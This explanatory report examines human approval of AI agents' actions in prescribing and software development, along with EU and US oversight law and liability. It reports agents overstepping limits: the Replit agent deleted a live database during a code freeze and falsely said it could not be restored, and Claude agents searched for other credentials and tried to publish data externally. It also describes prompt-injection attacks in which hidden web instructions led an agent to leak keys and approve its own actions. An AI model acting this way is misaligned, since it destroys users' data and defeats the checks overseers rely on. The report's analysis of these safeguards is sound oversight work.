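The reply that side effects are mild is persuasive for most of Nolla's eligible patients, and the state was right not to demand thousands of approvals before testing the app further. But that reply does not apply to a missed skin cancer or a patient wrongly cleared to use a retinoid in pregnancy. Those harms depend more on the app's screening than on the cream, so there is a much stronger case for carefully testing whether the app excludes the right patients than for having doctors approve more ordinary prescriptions.

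The argument also applies only to these drugs. Fadul hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13, and KSL reports that Nolla is exploring birth control. Combined contraceptive pills can cause rare but sometimes fatal blood clots, so prescribers have to identify the women at higher risk. Even if the app did this badly, there might well be no clots in a trial of 500 women. If Nolla asks to prescribe the pill, its record with acne creams should count for very little.

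## Deleted databases and approval gates in agent software

Software developers let AI agents change live systems before Utah let one renew a prescription, and some have lost data as a result. If a company copies its database before an agent changes it, the company can restore what the agent deletes, which is not possible with a tablet that a patient has swallowed.

### The Replit deletion

Replit is an online service where people describe an application in ordinary language and an agent writes, tests and runs it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application for SaaStr, his community for founders of software companies. Most of what is known about the incident comes from him.

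Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing without his permission. SaaStr says he gave eleven separate warnings in capital letters, though they may not all have concerned the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes him on the warnings just after describing another problem, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 invented people.

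The agent could run commands on the database throughout the freeze. The application used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped the records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent later attributed the deletion to panic. A language model can produce an explanation like this without reliable information about what caused its earlier output, so the explanation is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the database. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database and that every version was gone. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's own quick-start guide, a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin tried a rollback and posted on 19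 July that it had worked.

The deletion was therefore reversible, but only because a copy existed and Lemkin tested the agent's claim. If he had believed it, he might have started rebuilding the data from scratch. He later told Fortune he should have challenged the agent sooner. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which may explain the false claim. Users need to check the backup system itself to find out whether data can be restored.

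An experienced engineer would probably have kept test data separate from live data, so Lemkin bears some of the blame. But Replit advertised itself to people who could not code as the safest place to build software this way. Those customers could hardly be expected to know that the default setup was dangerous.

### Why the instruction did not stop the agent

An instruction is text that a language model takes into account when it picks its next action, whereas a permission is enforced by other software. If the agent's database account cannot delete records, a deletion command fails regardless of what the model decides. Lemkin's warnings were instructions and did not change the agent's permissions. On 20 July he complained publicly that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a service, and by his account the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

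Better models may follow instructions more reliably, but agents take many actions. If an agent ignored a prohibition once in 10,000 actions, a company whose agents took 50,000 actions a day would have about five violations a day.

An agent can also delete things that nobody told it to leave alone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user asking the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent searched the remote branches, stored on a server, for names that fit a pattern and deleted the matches. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

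In another example from Anthropic's incident log, an agent failed to log in partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access keys. Restricting an agent's own account is not enough if the agent can find the keys to a more powerful account.

Within days of Lemkin's posts, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads its contents through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure go live only when the user publishes them. The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval.

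The new arrangement would have protected Lemkin's data even if the agent had ignored the freeze. But human error can still delete data. For example, if a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, publishing deletes the column's data. SaaStr also doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze on the code.

### A gate for actions that may be irreversible

Taking away an agent's permissions is impractical when its job is to order a pizza or book a seat. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype that instead asks the user about actions that look irreversible. Its agents browse the web, run code and handle files. Each proposed action goes through the same procedure:

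1. The system looks up the label that the developers gave to this type of action, which is "always", "maybe" or "never" irreversible.
2. If the label is "never", as for scrolling a page, the action runs.
3. If the label is "always", as for uploading a file, the user has to approve or reject it.
4. If the label is "maybe", as for clicking a button, a language model examines the particular action and either lets it run or sends it to the user.

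Clicking has to be labeled "maybe" because a click can open a menu or pay for an order. The procedure spares the user from reviewing most harmless actions, but a wrong "never" label lets a dangerous action through unchecked, and a wrong verdict from the model can let one through too.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the prototype's safety with 24 attacks, such as fake browser updates and web pages containing hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded under the default settings. When the researchers switched off the protections, hidden instructions caused the agent to send out private access keys, and to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. An approval button therefore needs to be somewhere the agent can't press it.

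Besides the gate, the default settings ran the agents in isolated containers and gave them a browser without the user's passwords, so the test can't show how many attacks the gate alone would have stopped. Even if the 24 attacks were a representative sample, the attacks' true success rate could be as high as 12 percent.

A larger test measured the value of human help on 162 general research questions. The system answered 30.3 percent correctly on its own and 51.9 percent when it could consult a simulated user, a second language model that had a person's written plan for each task. The agent asked for help in only 10 percent of tasks, but the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18 percent of tasks because the agent had not produced one, so part of the gain came from the simulated user answering the questions itself.

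Twelve people also tried the prototype for an hour each. Several wanted to approve payments, but half thought that adding an item to a shopping cart needed no approval. One decided to trust the agent's ticket prices for an aquarium even after noticing that they had not come from the official website.

### Tying an approval to the final action

An approval can fail to control the action it was meant to cover. Suppose a programmer reviews and approves an agent's code on a web page, but the agent holds the credential that releases code to the live product. The agent could change the code after the review or release it without waiting for one, and a log entry recording an approval would not prevent either.

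Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose giving the credential to a separate program, called an adapter. The adapter performs the final action only if the recorded approval meets four conditions:

- The workflow actually passed through the kind of approval that this action requires.
- The decision was made under the version of the rules that the system fixed at the start.
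- The item about to go out is identical to the approved one. The adapter checks this by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from the content that change if the content does.
- If the system is reusing an earlier decision or applying an automatic rule, it has met the conditions for doing so and made a fresh record.

In the blood-pressure example, a doctor might approve 30 tablets of 10 mg. If the agent then changed the strength to 20 mg, the hashes would no longer match and the adapter would block the order. But if the doctor had approved the wrong strength, the adapter would still send the order, a limitation it shares with the barcode scanner at UCSF.

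Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the first condition on 999 artificial workflow plans, some with a missing or unsuitable approval step, and their software classified every plan correctly. They also reconstructed records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, and the hashes matched in every case where the original item was available. This suggests that the record-keeping is feasible, but they did not run the system on live work or test whether an agent could get around it.

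The design may be easy to bypass in practice. It works only if the agent can't obtain the credential, and Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it to whoever deploys the design to prevent that. They note that coding agents can typically access the user's own credentials when they run commands.

They also estimated what would happen if the system skipped some reviews, either because an identical case had come up before or because an automatic rule applied:

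| Type of work | Reviews skipped | Skipped reviews in which the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Translations | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | About 38% |

One rule caused much of the disagreement over translations. It released short, supposedly low-risk passages that had passed automatic checks of terminology and structure, but people had changed about 63 percent of the passages it added. Some had smoothed clumsy wording that the checks could not detect. An edit may be a matter of taste, so this figure is not an error rate. It does show that a rule can release many passages that reviewers would change, even when every passage passes its checks.

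### What frequent prompts do to attention

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. Most commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

To measure how carefully people check, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, but the testers didn't know that. They stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 percent. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, a decline one would expect from Bainbridge's account of monitoring.

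Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a language model decides whether to block each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 percent), and the testers had stopped only six of the commands it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, raising the catch rate by about half a percentage point over auto mode alone.

The study deserves some caution because Anthropic sells the product and designed the test. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose company's customer records were at stake might read more carefully, but would need to be far more careful to close a gap this wide.

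Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, an earlier version of auto mode missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmations do not make people safe, but points out that auto mode still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands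 in the later experiment.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite the catch rate of 13.6 percent. People may do better when they are asked less often, and about something that matters. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of its permission prompts. Many of those rejections probably reflect preferences rather than safety concerns, but they suggest that users read the plans.

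#### How few actions need a prompt

Most approval prompts may be unnecessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and found that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, if only irreversible actions needed approval, a person would review about eight of every 1,000.

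The figure is a rough guide at best. A language model classified the actions without seeing each customer's whole system, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. An agent that sends prescriptions to pharmacies would have a higher share. The same study found that 73 percent of actions appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", a much looser standard than prior approval.

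New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters. Stepping in works well when an agent goes off course slowly, but a database deletion may finish before anyone can react.

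### How reliable agents are

Careless approval matters more when agents often make serious mistakes. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic cites this as evidence that agents could work more independently than people currently let them, but it also means that the model would fail half of such tasks.

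A failed task may do no harm, since a program that doesn't work can be thrown away. The estimate also comes from tests in which mistakes had no real consequences. It is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would delete something valuable.

Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs). Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions passed without such attempts, so the incident doesn't show how often they happen.

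Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5, can work on large tasks for hours, which gives them more opportunities for error. If one action in 10,000 were seriously wrong, a task with 100 actions would have about a 1 percent chance of including one, and a task with 1,000 actions about a 10 percent chance. A model that made half as many errors per action but took twice as many actions would be no safer per task.

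### Making actions reversible

Developers can also reduce the number of actions that need approval by making more of them reversible, or by keeping the agent away from live data altogether. Replit now uses several of these methods:

| Method | Replit's version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The agent can read live data but not change it | The agent may find another credential |
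| Backups | Checkpoints save the code, files and connected databases | Restoring an old copy can lose newer data |
| Delayed execution | A removed live database can be recovered for seven days | Somebody has to notice in time |
| Test copies | Users can try changes on a temporary copy of the live system | The copy may not behave exactly like the original |

Limited permissions offer the strongest protection because they work even when nobody is paying attention. But they also prevent the agent from doing some useful work. Replit's agent, for example, can't repair a faulty customer record in the live database, so a person has to do it.

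Backups allow the agent to do more, but they need protection too, because an agent that can delete both the data and the backup can still cause a permanent loss. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says the service makes its copies automatically, so users do not have to remember to. They should still practise restoring one before they need it, since Lemkin learned only after the deletion that his rollback worked.

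Backups and delayed deletion cannot undo a leak, because restoring the original file does not remove copies that strangers have made. In another incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Anthropic has since added sending code or secrets externally to the actions that auto mode is designed never to approve, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

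Some of these methods carry over to prescribing. Doctronic's agent already has limited permissions, since it may not change a dose. A clinic could test a new version of an agent on copies of old records before using it with current patients. The clinic could also wait a day before sending a renewal to the pharmacy, so that a doctor could cancel it if a worrying test result arrived in the meantime. The delay would be useless if nobody checked for new results, and unsuitable for urgent drugs.

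## Laws that require a human decision, and who is held responsible

A clinic that uses an AI agent can choose how closely its doctors check the agent's work, but only within the law, and legal requirements differ widely. European Union law requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems, but does not generally require them to approve each action. Under US device law, much depends on whether a clinician can see the reasons for the software's advice. California reserves one type of decision for clinicians.

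### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and it must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The developer can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it, or both.

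The article then lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do. The last column applies each clause to a hypothetical agent that renews prescriptions:

| Clause | The person must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the agent cannot see blood tests |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Keep reading carefully after 200 good renewals |
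| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "no problems found" means a normal kidney test or no test |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Refuse a renewal, or cancel it at the pharmacy |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Suspend the agent and send waiting patients to a doctor |

None of these clauses requires prior approval. An agent could apparently renew prescriptions by itself as long as somebody could monitor, overrule and stop it. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although there are exceptions for policing and border control. The EU's lawmakers did not require a similar check for prescriptions.

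Clause 4(b) is probably the weakest protection, because people can be aware of automation bias and still be misled. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores despite their training. The right to stop a system is more useful for an insulin pump, which can return to its programmed background rate, than for a renewal agent, because stopping the agent does not help a patient who has already taken the wrong tablets.

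*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the EU AI Act sets separate requirements for accuracy, risk management, data and record keeping. Article 14, on human oversight, particularly addresses the risks that remain after a developer has met those requirements, so oversight is not supposed to make up for a bad system.

#### Which medical systems it covers, and when

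Medical software can be high-risk under the Act because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before sale. EU device rules put most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in this group, so an agent that chose or renewed drugs would probably belong to it. Software can also be high-risk because the Act names its use, such as emergency triage or deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. An agent that only booked appointments would probably fall outside both groups.

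In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the named uses and until 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. Hospitals therefore have not yet worked under Article 14 as binding law.

### The FDA's test for decision-support software

The FDA regulates only some of the AI tools used in health care as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes certain software that supports clinicians' decisions. The agency explains how it interprets this exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued three weeks earlier. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript, sets out four criteria, all of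 which the software must meet to avoid being a device:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

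A program that tells a doctor that the blood-pressure patient's kidney test is overdue, and shows the guideline behind the reminder, would probably meet all four criteria. An insulin pump fails the first because repeated glucose readings form a pattern. Nolla's acne app probably fails it too, since the guidance treats any photograph analysed for a medical purpose as a medical image. An agent that renews a prescription without a doctor fails the third.

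The fourth criterion comes closest to the problem at UCSF, where people approved an order without independent information about whether it was right. The FDA recommends that software identify the data it used, point out missing or unexpected values, explain in plain language how it reached its recommendation, and put the most important information first. A summary with the note "kidney test missing" would be much more useful to a doctor than one with only "renewal appropriate".

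Software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that the agency previously dealt with urgency under the third criterion and still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. The rule also seems to overlook workload, since a doctor with 300 routine renewals to approve before lunch has very little time for each, even though none is urgent.

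The criteria describe what the software is intended to do, so software could meet all four even if most doctors never opened the explanation. Under the guidance, developers may sometimes need to test whether clinicians can use it. Planting errors, as Anthropic did with its coding agent, would show whether clinicians notice them.

If software fails the test, the FDA's device rules can apply to it, although the agency chooses not to enforce them for some low-risk products. Failing does not make the software illegal or require a person to approve each action. The FDA has cleared insulin pumps that adjust doses by themselves, and a company with good enough evidence might eventually get clearance for an agent that prescribes by itself.

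### Whether Utah's prescribing agents are medical devices

In the United States, the states regulate medical practice and the FDA regulates medical devices. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, points out that Utah's waiver covers only state rules and that federal compliance is a separate concern.

The Associated Press reported in July 2026 that Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the state-regulated practice of medicine. They would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. Utah takes a similar view of its authority. Its Department of Commerce announced the pilot as a program that lets AI "legally participate in medical decision-making".

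Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, disagrees. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), he argues that the agent meets the definition of a device in the FDA's own guidance documents. The January guidance strongly supports him, since it says that software that makes recommendations to patients rather than health professionals meets that definition.

Doctronic's case is stronger while doctors approve every renewal, because it can argue that the software only supports a licensed professional. The chatbot weakens that argument by questioning patients directly, and the argument no longer works once renewals go out without a doctor's approval.

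Utah is right that states decide who may practise medicine, but the software could still be a medical device regulated by the FDA. The FDA regulates a surgeon's instruments even though the state licenses the surgeon. Utah's contract with Doctronic, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), allows for this possibility by making the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs.

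#### The FDA's latest position

The FDA has not settled the dispute. Bressman wrote in April that the FDA had not commented publicly on the Utah pilot. In July, an FDA spokesperson told AP that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, but did not say whether Doctronic needed authorisation.

On 18 August, the FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, including agents. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says the paper is not guidance and does not propose a policy change. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

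The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites two of its examples, in which unsupervised software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would be less risky than unsupervised software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice to patients might also count as riskier than the same advice to doctors, because patients are less able to check it.

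Companies would first test the finished product, not just its underlying language model, and then confirm that it works in realistic clinical conditions. For agents, the tests would check whether they recognise errors in their tools and pause for a person before taking irreversible actions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that testing is difficult partly because these products can respond differently to similar inputs, and changes to the underlying model can alter their behaviour.

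The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if it is monitored more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which advises companies seeking clearance, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of the software and that monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. But monitoring finds some failures only after they have hurt someone, and spot checks like those planned for Nolla could easily miss a rare harm. Accepting more uncertainty before launch seems much more reasonable for acne cream than for an anticoagulant.

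The comment period ended on 19 October. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would help inform future guidance.

It is unclear whether the FDA has cleared any device that uses generative AI for a regulated function. MedTech Dive says no such device is on the market, but Innolitics says the agency cleared a product from UpDoc in December 2025. According to Innolitics, a language model handles the product's conversations, while a fixed protocol governs the clinical part, under a clinician's supervision. The two accounts may differ over whether the language model itself performs a regulated function.

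### The Healthy Technology Act and state proposals

US federal law allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only when a practitioner "licensed by law" has prescribed them. In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, that would allow AI to count as such a practitioner. The AI would qualify only if a state had authorised it by statute to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the technology.

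The bill would therefore not let a state act alone. Even if Utah's waiver met the first condition, Doctronic's agent would still need FDA authorisation to qualify.

The bill had not left committee when Bressman wrote in April 2026, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Bressman thinks the bill's existence suggests that the legality of AI prescribing is at least unsettled. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes propose bills to clarify what they believe the law already allows.

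AP reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of these bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports AI. Its health policy director attributes the opposition mainly to economic fears among doctors and other health workers. Doctors do have an interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, but their question about whether the agents are safe still needs an answer.

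Bressman also supports licensing AI, but under a national standard. He compares the present situation to American medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed wide differences in the quality of medical schools and led to common training standards. He wants AI systems to demonstrate defined skills before they treat patients and to be monitored afterwards. A national standard would make it harder for a company to start in whichever state required the least evidence.

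### California's rule for insurance decisions

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

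The ban on software decisions covers denials but does not mention approvals. This makes sense because a wrong denial may leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval often costs only money. Prescribing needs a different division between human and software decisions, because a patient may bleed if an agent wrongly approves an anticoagulant or have a stroke if it wrongly refuses one.

SB 1120 is stricter than Article 14 about who decides, and its requirement to consider the patient's own history should make the review more than a formality. But a tired reviewer could still accept the software's proposed denial after a quick look. Neither law sets a minimum for how many of the software's errors reviewers must catch.

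### Green's objection to oversight rules

In 2022, the public policy scholar Ben Green published a study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are generally unable to do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies legitimize flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, and then avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all.

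A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

A decision by Utah's AI office is a good example of Green's concern. The office used the physicians' review as a reason not to require Doctronic to retrieve patients' health records, even though those records would have made the review more effective.

Green proposed that agencies justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review. For a prescribing agent, that could mean testing its human reviewers before launch on orders with known errors and publishing how many they caught.

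His argument is less persuasive as a case for removing human checks. He studied mostly people who supervised government decisions, and some medical checks prevent harm. Nurses in the Boston hospitals stopped many wrong orders, and emergency orders had fewer errors when pharmacists verified them. A hospital can keep a check that catches half of the errors without claiming that it makes the system safe, but it should still count the errors the check misses when deciding whether to use the agent.

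### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had only limited control. The operator was the person closest to the accident, and blaming them protects the system and the people who designed it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

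One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly manually with unreliable readings. Much of the public discussion focused on the serious mistakes they made. She argues that people should also look at how automation had shaped the pilots' skills and left them with the hardest part of the job. Bainbridge makes a similar point about operators who must take over during a failure.

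The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught after the death at Vanderbilt only partly fits this pattern, because she could have read the name on the vial. A doctor who approves an agent's renewals may have much less control. In the earlier example, the doctor approves 50 wrong renewals out of 10,000. Each would look like her mistake, even if the company chose how much of the record she saw and how quickly she had to work.

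The American Medical Association (AMA) raised the same problem in October 2026. According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, the AMA warned that unclear liability rules could leave physicians blamed even when they cannot properly oversee or overrule an AI system. It added that patients may be unable to recover damages for defective or badly introduced AI. The AMA represents doctors and wants to limit their liability, but its concern about patients does not depend on that interest.

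### What doctors and nurses expect

Health workers in Germany expect much the same. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses between November 2025 and February 2026 for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026). The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes and began with a short explanation of AI agents.

The physicians and nurses expected to remain responsible for work they had handed to an agent. Physicians talked more about being held accountable for bad outcomes, and nurses about having to notice and deal with errors. One nurse said that a patient harmed by an AI system would come to the staff about it, even if the staff had not made the decision.

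They were generally more comfortable with agents that handled scheduling or paperwork than with agents that made uncertain or risky clinical decisions. They also doubted that agents would save as much work as their makers promise, because somebody would have to check what the agents had done, which Mache and colleagues call "second-order workload". One nurse worried about never feeling finished, since the agent would keep running after her own tasks were done. If a hospital cuts staff hours by the amount an agent is supposed to save, the remaining staff may have no time for the checking they are responsible for.

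The participants wanted clear rules about what an agent may do alone, what needs approval and when a person must step in. They also wanted training, a say in how the system is introduced, and a way to find out why the agent acted. These requests are sensible, but training alone won't be enough.

The study records participants' expectations, mostly about technology they had not used. Its sample of 25 volunteers from one country can't show how common these views are, and the interviews can't establish who would be legally liable. But they do show why a doctor might resist an agent that performs well if she would be held responsible for its errors.

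### The case for keeping a named person

Making a doctor answerable also protects patients. A doctor who could lose a licence or be sued has a strong reason to refuse a doubtful order. The patient knows whom to ask for an explanation, and if she is harmed, she can bring a malpractice claim under established law. The law on harm caused by medical AI is much less settled. If a state stopped requiring a responsible doctor before it had another way to compensate patients, it could leave them worse off.

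This is a strong argument for requiring someone to be responsible, but a name on a prescription does not guarantee that anyone is. Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes them, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The names of Doctronic's prescribers may eventually be used in the same way. A name gives the patient someone to contact, but it does not mean that anyone has considered her case.

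Divided responsibility can also block a patient's claim. The doctor could say that she reasonably relied on the agent, and the company could say that a doctor approved the order. A fairer rule would hold the company responsible for the agent's errors even if a doctor had approved the order, and hold the doctor responsible only for problems she had the information, time and authority to catch. The patient could then seek compensation without having to prove which of them should have noticed the mistake. The company would also have a financial reason to give reviewers better information.

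The objection to this rule is that it could make useful services more expensive or discourage companies from offering them. At $4 a renewal, Doctronic would need 25,000 renewals to bring in $100,000, so even one serious claim could be costly. Insurance would spread that cost. If no insurer would cover the agent at an affordable price, the company might have reason to leave riskier drugs off the agent's formulary.

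Congress has not set a rule for dividing liability. In October 2026, Senator Bill Cassidy released a draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act, that would require a public meeting to recommend how to divide it among developers, hospitals, clinicians, insurers and others. Mintz notes that Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of the year, so another member would have to take up the proposal.

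## What the cases share, and how to decide which steps to automate

EU and US law mostly leave hospitals and companies to decide which steps of a workflow need a person's approval. The earlier cases offer some guidance because they differ in how badly an error could hurt someone and how quickly anyone could notice and correct it.

| Case | Worst realistic harm | Time to detect an error | Ability to undo it | Quality of the check | Evidence before release |
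|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic overdose at UCSF | Death | Hours | Staff could only treat the effects | Three people relied on the same order | General studies of electronic ordering |
| Wrong drug at Vanderbilt | Death | About 30 minutes | Possible for a few minutes | No pharmacist and no scanner | Not reported |
| Hospital orders released by software | Depends on the drug | Until a nurse or doctor notices | Easy before the dose, hard afterwards | Fixed rules | Varies by hospital |
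| Insulin pumps | Death | Minutes, if the sensor is accurate | Partly, by changing later doses | New glucose readings every few minutes | Randomised trials |
| Doctronic's renewals | Death, for some drugs | Days to months | The patient can stop the drug | Doctors see mainly what the agent gathered | A test on urgent-care visits, not renewals |
| Nolla's acne prescriptions | Usually mild, but serious if the app misses a cancer or pregnancy | Days to weeks | Usually, by stopping the cream | Doctors rely on much the same information as the app | The company's own tests |
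| Replit's deleted database | Permanent loss of data | Within days | Yes, because a copy existed | An instruction that the agent could ignore | Not reported |

The severity of the possible harm does not by itself explain where automation worked. Too much insulin can kill, but an automated pump gets new glucose readings from the patient within minutes. The people who checked orders at UCSF and renewals in Utah had little independent information to judge them by.

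Being able to undo an error helps only if somebody notices it in time, and nobody did at Vanderbilt. Seven cases cannot show which column matters most, especially since several became known only because something went wrong.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses a similar list to decide how far to automate actions in software security, and ranks reversibility first. It adds two properties that the table leaves out. The first is the time available. If a decision has to be made faster than a competent person can review it, as with an insulin pump, the only choices are to automate it or not do it that way. The second is whether somebody might deliberately feed the system false information, for example to obtain another patient's drugs.

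### A simple comparison of expected harm

Prior approval is worthwhile if the errors it stops matter more than the delays and mistakes it adds. A rough way to compare them is to ask whether:

p × d × (1 − r) × H > (1 − p) × f × W + c

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of the agent's actions that are wrong | 0.02 |
| d | Share of those errors that the reviewer catches | 0.5 |
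| r | Chance that someone would put an error right in time without the review | 0.5 |
| H | Harm from an error that nobody puts right | 100 |
| f | Share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks | 0.1 |
| W | Harm from wrongly blocking a correct action | 1 |
| c | Cost of review and delay for each action | 0.2 |

The formula is an aid to judgement, not an established clinical standard. Its units are arbitrary. Here one unit is the harm of needlessly delaying one renewal, so an error with H = 100 is as bad as 100 needless delays.

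With the example values, the left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5. The right side is 0.98 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.2, or about 0.3, so prior approval is worthwhile. If the harm is only 10, the left side falls to 0.05 and prior approval is no longer worthwhile. The same is true if the harm stays at 100 but the reviewer catches only one error in ten, which lowers the left side to 0.1.

With the other values held fixed, approval stops being worthwhile if H falls below about 60, the catch rate below about 30 percent, or the error rate below about 1.2 percent. The testers who caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would be well under the 30 percent threshold.

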